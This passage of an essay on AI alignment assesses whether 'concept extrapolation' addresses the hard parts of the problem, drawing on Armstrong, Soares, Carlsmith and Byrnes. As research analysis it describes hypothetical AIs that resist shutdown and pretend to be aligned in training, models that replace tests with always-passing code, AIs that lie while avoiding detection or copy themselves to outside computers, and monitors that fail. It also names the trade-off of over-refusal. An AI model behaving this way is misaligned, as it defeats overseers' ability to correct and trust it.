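This result is stronger than Filan's challenge in one respect, because the AI can't determine what the person wants even when given their whole policy, including what they would do at every future length of the blockchain. But the result holds only for "reasonable" programming languages, since someone could invent a language in which the right explanation was a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann offer mainly qualitative arguments that the realistic explanation is complex, and call the claim a conjecture.

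People can infer one another's preferences, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which they can't have learned from observation alone. One is that people usually mean what they say. A designer who labels pictures of happy people relies on the same assumption, so concept extrapolation starts with more information than an AI that only watches behaviour. But people's assumptions don't always match. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people's opinions of their own values depended on the order of the questions. Two well-informed observers with different assumptions could therefore attribute different values to the same person.

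### Four standards for success

If every concept has one correct extrapolation, an AI succeeds by finding it, even if everyone dislikes the answer. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* offers a reason for optimism on this view. It argues that philosophy doesn't require experiments, that humans presumably know many things about it, and that AI could plausibly imitate whatever makes this knowledge possible. This would help with concepts like energy, but a surprising discovery about happiness would be hard to tell from a mistake, because no experiment could distinguish them.

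Armstrong rejects the idea of a "true essence of human value" but thinks some extrapolations are much better than others. On AXRP he gave the example of the claim that all men are created equal, which people later extended to votes for women. That extension contradicted what the claim's writers intended, but Armstrong sees it as fairly direct. He also thinks that if we discarded legal equality and built a new concept from people's feelings about fairness, the result might be quite different.

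By this standard, an AI succeeds if its extrapolation is adequate and humanity survives it. Armstrong admits that "doing well" is a judgement based on our values, which also have to be extrapolated. For example, we count votes for women as a success partly because we live after the change and agree with it. People whose values had developed differently might be just as satisfied with their own history.

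A more permissive, pluralist position holds that, within limits, many answers are equally acceptable. Shapiro and Roberts describe how communities can deal with open texture by deciding a new case, letting a word have several meanings, or coining new terms such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". On this view, an AI would fail if it contradicted clear cases or made a choice that belonged to the community. The position differs from Armstrong's mainly in how an AI should choose among acceptable options. Armstrong would have it keep looking for a better one, whereas a pluralist might let it toss a coin or hold a vote.

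*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) offers a standard that is demanding but doesn't require objective answers. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, sees philosophy as a way of extending concepts beyond familiar cases. People compare their intuitions with general principles and revise both until they fit together. Goodman first described this method, which was later named reflective equilibrium.

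Carlsmith's example is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to this case. We may still care a lot about how an AI does it, and want it to use our way of reasoning because it is ours. That way of reasoning could be complicated, specific to humans and poorly understood. Teaching it to an AI may therefore be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them mathematics. Carlsmith expects that advanced AI systems will eventually be able to reason this way, and that the main challenge will be getting them to do so.

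On this account, an AI succeeds if it extends a concept as humans would endorse on reflection. Manipulation is Carlsmith's most important test case. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but emotional rhetoric is harder to classify, and an AI that can predict our reactions far better than any advertiser will face cases unlike any we know. It can't always ask us, because the way it words the question may determine our answer. Carlsmith thinks some mistakes here could be catastrophic but others would matter little. For example, if we value life and find a self-replicating computer pattern, the features that make it a borderline case of life may also give us less reason to care about it.

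The standard applies to scientific concepts as well as ethical ones. Carlsmith suspects that there may be no "true answer" about whether some of our concepts still apply after our scientific ontology changes, and that whether they do may depend partly on whether we are inclined to keep using them. That fits "mass" fairly well but seems less plausible for energy, since physicists with different habits would probably have arrived at the same quantity.

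Carlsmith acknowledges that people might reflect in different ways and reach different conclusions, so the designers also have to decide whose reflection counts. A commenter on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* thought the essay understated the difficulty, because we don't have a good explicit understanding of what philosophy is or should be. We can recognise good examples, and Carlsmith proposes collecting them and training on them. But an AI that learned to reason from those examples would have to extend "good philosophy" to new cases too, and the examples might fit more than one way of extending it.

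## Whether concept extrapolation reaches the hard part of alignment

Armstrong believes that extending concepts well would solve most of the alignment problem. Several critics doubt that an AI would act on the extended concepts. An AI might, for example, learn to extend "happy" to people with amnesia as a thoughtful person would, and still do nothing to make anyone happy. Carlsmith's work raises the possibility that a safe AI may not need to extend human concepts so accurately.

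### Armstrong's argument

On AXRP, Armstrong called concept extrapolation "the very center" of alignment. He gave the argument there and in emails that Soares quotes in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). It has five steps:

1. When an AI becomes more capable, its model of the world changes and presumably improves.
2. Its goals come from an earlier, simpler model, in which simple proxies for what people want work well enough.
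3. In the new model, a proxy and the thing it stood for can come apart, so pursuing the proxy can do harm.
4. The AI therefore has to extend its goals whenever its model changes.
5. If it does this well, it will stay aligned as it becomes more capable.

The first step isn't true of every gain in capability. An AI that gets faster chips or more money can do more without learning anything new. But it may then reach situations that its goals never covered, and it would still have to extend those goals.

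Armstrong also argues for the fourth step more directly. Designers want AI to bring about a safe world in which humanity survives and flourishes, but nobody has defined those words for every future that an AI could create. Any method that aims at such a world has to extend their definitions somehow. This is a good argument that concept extrapolation is necessary for an AI with very broad aims, but it gives much less support to the fifth step, which claims that concept extrapolation is nearly sufficient.

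Armstrong said that no theory shows that the approach must work or that it must fail. People's judgements about every short, realistic situation contain a finite amount of information, and he thinks an AI could extend them safely to extreme situations. He considers the difficulty of doing this mostly a question for experiments.

### Whether the intended goal is a close second

Armstrong's main example of how this could work is the AI that learned from videos of happy people. He concedes that "more such videos" will always fit the training data best, because the designers rewarded the videos themselves and not the happiness of the people in them, some of whom may have been acting. But he conjectures that "make people happy" fits nearly as well, and much better than goals about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He calls this a strong belief but adds, "I have not proven this result."

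Armstrong's test for splintering, which weights each candidate by exp(−misfit − complexity), gives a rough idea of what the conjecture means. Suppose the video goal fits perfectly and has a complexity of 5, while the goal about people has a misfit of 1 and a complexity of 7. The goal about people then has about 5% of the video goal's weight. A goal about Jupiter's moons is unrelated to the videos, so it could fit a thousand happy or sad labels only by listing them. Each label adds about 0.69 to its complexity, or 693 in total, which makes its weight smaller than the video goal's by a factor of about 10²⁹⁹.

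These numbers are invented, but the reasoning behind them is plausible. A goal about people is easy to state if the AI's world model already contains people and their moods. Language models learn a lot about both from human writing, which makes the conjecture more believable now than it was in 2022.

The difficulty is that many goals about people would have similar weights. An AI could aim at smiles, at certain brain chemicals, at cheerful answers to surveys, or at what the designers actually meant. Armstrong hopes to find a formula that identifies wireheading without referring to human values, and gives this a 40% chance. The formula would use the fact that a measurement is a small, simple part of the universe, while the real goal concerns a much larger part. It might eliminate goals that refer to the video feed, but it would not eliminate the goal of fixing everyone's face in a smile, which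 is wrong even though it concerns people all over the world.

Armstrong thinks that once an AI is unsure whether its goal is happy people or videos of happy people, "Most of the battle is already won". The number of remaining candidate goals needn't be a serious obstacle, since twenty reliable answers are enough to choose among a million candidates if each answer eliminates half of them. Armstrong's claim therefore depends on whether people can recognise the right goal, and on whether the AI will pursue it once they have.

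He also says that if concept extrapolation worked far better than he expects, designers could get good results by only vaguely indicating which outcomes are good. The worse it works, the more training data they will need, and they will never have perfect data.

### Understanding a goal without pursuing it

Humans show that a mind can understand the goal it was shaped for and ignore it. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), uses the example of inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an animal and its relatives pass on. Natural selection favoured apes with high fitness, but the apes evolved hunger and sexual desire rather than a desire for fitness itself. Their descendants became intelligent enough to understand fitness, yet they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing.

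Biologists have extrapolated this concept well enough to apply it to bacteria, worker bees and species that died out millions of years ago, but hardly any biologists want to maximise it in their own lives.

Soares expects something similar to happen with AI, and calls it the "sharp left turn". He thinks that at some point an AI's abilities will start to generalise far beyond its training, to fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but its goals will not. His reason is that bad reasoning leads to mistakes about bridges, markets and molecules alike, so many kinds of training push an AI towards the same general skills. Those skills are useful for almost any goal, so nothing similar pushes the AI towards the goal its designers had in mind.

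In Soares's hypothetical example, a company trains an AI on many video games and teaches it to let certain characters remove it from a game. The AI complies throughout its training. When it becomes much more capable, it realises that it can't achieve anything after someone shuts it down, and starts to resist.

Soares thinks aiming a powerful AI at anything at all is harder than deciding what to aim it at. If he is right, concept extrapolation mostly addresses the easier problem, because it gives designers a list of goals they might aim the AI at.

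Armstrong's answer is to link goals and capabilities by design. He wants an AI to update its reward function whenever it moves to a new world model, so that increases in capability "lead immediately to alignment increases", or at least to changes in alignment. In HappyFaces, his much simplified example, the labelled faces represent the AI's familiar environment, and the unlabelled ones, where text and expression can conflict, represent its richer world model. The algorithm takes the first step towards better alignment when it produces a second candidate for its reward.

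Soares replied that asking for labels on ambiguous data was a good, simple idea and that not trying it would be embarrassing. But he saw it as a "nice extra saving throw" for someone who already knew how to aim a powerful AI. He had said that work on model splintering might contribute to solving the main problem, but only if it went far better than he expected. In a footnote, he placed concept extrapolation among approaches that mostly don't address the core difficulty but might make AI a little safer if other research addressed it.

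This seems a fair judgement of what Armstrong has published. A procedure for updating an AI's goals also has to keep working through the gain in capability. If the procedure is a separate program, a much more capable AI may find a way around it. If it is instead one of the AI's own motives, the AI learned it in training, and Soares's argument applies to it as much as to any other motive.

The comparison with evolution has weaknesses, however. A commenter on *A central AI alignment problem* pointed out that evolution selects behaviour directly, while some AI systems learn a world model and a reward function separately and then plan with both. The commenter expected this to help goals generalise, though not nearly enough to solve the problem. Language models also learn many human concepts before anyone rewards their behaviour, whereas apes had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could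 have turned into a motive.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also considers evolution a poor analogy. It presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities, and attributes the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems. Its own conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

Supervision matters because people can check an AI's goals after each gain in capability only if they control how the gains occur. Soares expects many gains to come from what the AI works out for itself, much as people owe their technology to culture and textbooks rather than genetic changes. An AI that learned this way could change its world model several times between checks.

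### Getting an extrapolated goal into a neural network

Even a perfectly extrapolated reward may not become an AI's goal. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland reviewed the company Aligned AI in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022). Larsen liked its focus on distribution shift, which he considered one of the hard parts of alignment, but he couldn't see how to combine its approach with deep learning. He put the chance that deep learning would lead to artificial general intelligence at about 95%, and Lifland put it above 80%.

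The problem arises because training a network on a reward does not directly give it that reward as a goal. The reward scores the network's actions, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. Two networks that behave identically in training get identical scores, even if they are pursuing different goals.

A better reward therefore affects a network only through the situations the network trains in. The ACE agent had to practise with its new reward on the new levels of the video game CoinRun, and the shield-collecting agent learned the wrong priorities even though its reward was clear from the start. Designers can't safely let a powerful AI practise with opportunities to seize control of a country.

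Larsen thought the approach might suit a different design, model-based reinforcement learning, in which an AI predicts the results of possible plans and chooses between them. Its designers might be able to make it choose the plan that scores best on an extrapolated reward.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of AI systems that would resemble the human brain, was happy to assume a design of this kind. Even so, he could not get Armstrong's account to "hang together". Byrnes was cautiously optimistic that a simple monitor could detect when an AI's goals had become ambiguous, but he found problems with everything the AI might do next:

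- It could reject every doubtful plan. It might then do nothing at all, and its developers would probably turn down its caution until it became useful.
- A simple program could pause the AI and ask a person. The person would have to understand what the AI was thinking, which is much harder than looking at an ambiguous picture.
- The AI could itself want to ask for clarification. But "asking for clarification" is another concept that it would have to extend, for example to a drunk supervisor or a leading question, and no independent safeguard would catch its mistakes.

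Armstrong told Byrnes that he had a great answer but could not make it public yet.

Another of Byrnes's examples is more favourable to concept extrapolation. Suppose designers show an AI many videos of people deceiving one another, all labelled as bad. The AI could learn not to deceive anyone, or it could learn to prevent deception by anyone. The second goal is far more dangerous, because an AI with that goal might try to control everybody. An algorithm that listed both goals would help a great deal, since a person could easily tell them apart.

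Byrnes's more recent *Reward Function Design* gives a reason to think that designers can't avoid the problem by improving rewards. If training keeps adjusting an AI's desires to match its reward, the AI will eventually exploit the reward's mistakes. It might, for instance, kidnap people's families to force them to give it good ratings. Developers could prevent some of this by stopping or limiting the adjustments, but the AI would then have to extend its existing desires to new situations, which is the problem of concept extrapolation again. Byrnes has no neat solution to this dilemma. The dilemma supports Armstrong's claim that the problem is central, but not the claim that a known method can solve it.

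### When an AI influences its own evidence

The algorithm in HappyFaces has no control over which images it receives, whereas an agent acting in the world partly decides what it will see. Suppose an agent already tends to treat the text as its goal and can choose which faces to examine. If it looks only at faces whose captions match their expressions, the mix rate in its data will be zero, and methods that look for disagreement will have no examples that separate the two features. The agent need not do this deliberately, since it may have no reason to look at other faces.

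An AI that can influence people's judgements creates a harder problem. People can punish only the lies they discover, so punishing an AI for lying amounts to punishing it for getting caught. *Reward Function Design* argues that an AI trained this way will learn to avoid getting caught, because training will reward any lies that people miss.

The red furred cube is an easier case because a factory manager can look at it and say which bin it belongs in. Honesty and not getting caught differ only when a lie succeeds, and nobody can label a lie they haven't noticed. Designers could create situations in which they secretly know the truth, but a capable AI might learn to recognise these. Byrnes is more interested in rewards that depend on an AI's thoughts as well as its behaviour, which would require tools for reading those thoughts.

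These doubts make it hard to judge how much the image experiments show. Rob Bensinger, who helped write and edit Soares's posts, did not expect much overlap between making an image classifier cautious and making a powerful AI safe. He compared the two tasks to building a safe bridge and a safe elevator. He also worried that people who heard image classifiers called "aligned" would think the original problem was closer to a solution than it was.

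Gorman agreed that aligning a powerful AI is not just a larger version of making today's systems robust. But nobody knows when or where superintelligence will appear, so she wanted to reduce the problem to something researchers could study now. She said some of the methods might carry over, and called this "a hopeful statement".

Armstrong said on AXRP that people often misunderstand this part of the plan. He would never trust a method with a powerful AI just because it had worked on pictures. The experiments are meant to help him develop a theory, which he would rely on only if it were solid enough. He compared the experiments to the simple thought experiments about falling objects that led to relativity.

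HappyFaces contains an ambiguity, but it lacks an agent that gains from one answer, which is part of what makes the real problem difficult. The tests in which an agent might tamper with measurements are closer to the real problem, because the tampering is what produces the false evidence. Even in those tests, the learner that separates the candidates is not the agent doing the tampering. A better test of Armstrong's claim would use an algorithm that must find ambiguities in its own goals while acting on one interpretation of them.

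### Misread goals and cheating in current models

Failures of current AI systems give some indication of which difficulty matters more. After a failure, one can ask the model what its user wanted. If the answer is wrong, the model misunderstood the goal. If it is right, then either the model couldn't do the task or it was pursuing something else, and a better understanding of the goal would not have helped.

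Some failures reported in 2026 look like misunderstandings. For example, some coding agents acted on the wrong target when their instructions were unclear. Better methods for noticing and resolving ambiguity should help here.

Cheating on programming tasks is different because it probably doesn't come from misunderstanding the task. *Reward Function Design* describes a reward that gives a model points when its code passes a set of tests. The model can get a high score by replacing the tests with code that always reports success. To see that this will work, a model has to know what the tests do. Today's language models can also usually explain, if asked, that the user wanted a working program.

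Concept extrapolation could still help with this kind of cheating, but it would have to improve the reward rather than the model's understanding. While a model can't edit its tests, "passes the tests" and "works" are nearly equivalent. Once it can edit them, the reward splinters because code can pass without working. A scoring system that kept both criteria as candidate interpretations of the reward could withhold points when they conflicted. Developers would need such a system during training, before the model learned that cheating earns points.

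Emergent misalignment, in which harmful training on one subject makes a model harmful in general, lies between these two kinds of failure. The model can presumably still recognise harmful advice, but the training examples are ambiguous about how the model itself should behave. Developers can't resolve that ambiguity just by giving the model a better definition of harm.

Soares said in 2022 that he would not be reassured if language models learned to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, because he expected that to happen anyway. Some models can state a task correctly and still cheat on it, which supports this part of his view. This cheating provides little evidence about a sharp left turn, since it happens on the kinds of task the models were trained on. Current models also follow instructions acceptably most of the time, including in many situations unlike their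 training, and a full account has to explain these successes too.

### Whether a safe AI needs human concepts

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that modern training methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange, inhuman drives. These drives happen to produce good behaviour in training, but would lead to catastrophe in a more powerful system or in very different situations. If they are right, an AI whose concept of happiness is slightly wrong could be as deadly as one that wants only videos.

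In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) accepts much of this reasoning for an AI that has long-term goals for the whole world and optimises for them extremely hard. In such a system, alien motives are a serious problem, and even human-like motives with small flaws could be. But he doesn't think developers need to build such a system. He thinks they need AI systems that follow instructions safely, which leaves more room for error.

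Suppose someone asks an AI to design a better solar panel, and the AI notices that it could copy itself to an outside computer and acquire more resources. Carlsmith thinks the most important thing is that the AI rejects this option. It doesn't need a correct idea of human flourishing in the year 3000. Its reason for refusing might even seem bizarre to us, as long as it refuses every dangerous option it actually meets. Carlsmith compares such systems to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough for practical use outside their training data even though they make some mistakes no person would make.

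Carlsmith would avoid building systems like Armstrong's happy-video AI, which fills the universe with whatever scores highest. If developers can avoid building them, they may never need to extend the concept of "happy" in a way that holds up under extreme optimisation. This weakens the argument that concept extrapolation is necessary, because that argument assumes an AI whose task is to bring about a flourishing world.

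Carlsmith admits several limits to this reply. An AI that also has long-term goals may look for the nearest harmful plan that its scruples don't rule out. For example, an AI that refuses to lie may mislead people with carefully chosen truths. It may also pretend to be aligned during training. The stranger its motives, the harder it is to predict how they will apply to a new case. Carlsmith is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which could help researchers make the next generation safe. It still seems extremely dangerous to him to rely on strange drives to stop a smarter-than-human AI from seeking power, and he shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm that anyone might need to try it.

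Carlsmith's proposal also needs some concept extrapolation. An AI can refuse to deceive, manipulate or escape control only if something in it responds correctly to new forms of these things. Carlsmith treats manipulation as an important test of whether an AI can extend a concept as people would want. *Reward Function Design* gives a similar example of an AI that weighs its goal of making paperclips against the requirement that "the humans will remain in control". That phrase is clear enough in a laboratory, but much less so in an economy where AI systems make most decisions and people approve them without understanding them.

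Still, the task is smaller, because a designer who wants an AI to refuse to manipulate people can accept many false alarms. Refusing a harmless request usually does little harm. This approach doesn't work for an AI meant to maximise happiness, because the outcome that scores highest may be one where its concept of happiness is wrong. Carlsmith's view therefore seems more persuasive than Yudkowsky and Soares's for systems that people can supervise and that face a limited range of dangerous situations. It becomes less persuasive as systems gain the ability to create situations nobody has considered.

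### The parts of the problem it can address

Concept extrapolation is most useful for discovering that a goal, an instruction or a rating has more than one meaning, and for listing those meanings. This assumes that the learner can represent the intended meaning, that it has seen or can predict cases where the meanings differ, and that the AI whose goals are in question hasn't distorted those cases. Choosing among the meanings requires another source of information, such as a person who understands the options.

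The founders of Aligned AI believed that solving value extrapolation was "necessary and almost sufficient" for alignment. The claim that it is necessary is well supported for any AI that pursues broad goals in a changing world, and a limited version of that claim applies to an AI that only follows instructions. The claim that it is almost sufficient holds only if developers already know how to build an AI that reliably pursues whatever its reward function specifies. Nobody has shown how to do this with a large neural network, and the sharp left turn, if it happens, would break any link between the reward function and the AI's goals that wasn't robust to a large gain in ability.

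A separate monitor could use concept extrapolation without solving that problem. It could keep several candidate meanings of "deception" or "what the user asked for" and stop any action that they classified differently. The AI taking the actions wouldn't have to share or care about these concepts, so this would fit well with Carlsmith's aim of making AI systems reject dangerous options.

However, the monitor would have to interpret what the AI was doing. Soares raises this problem for a proposed tool that would report what an AI knows. He compares using the tool to scanning our ancestors' brains throughout evolution. The scans might make sense for millions of years, then stop making sense once the animals invented language and began to think about abstract mathematics. A monitor that had learned its concepts from a weaker AI could fail at a similar point, and its candidates might all classify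 a harmful action as safe.
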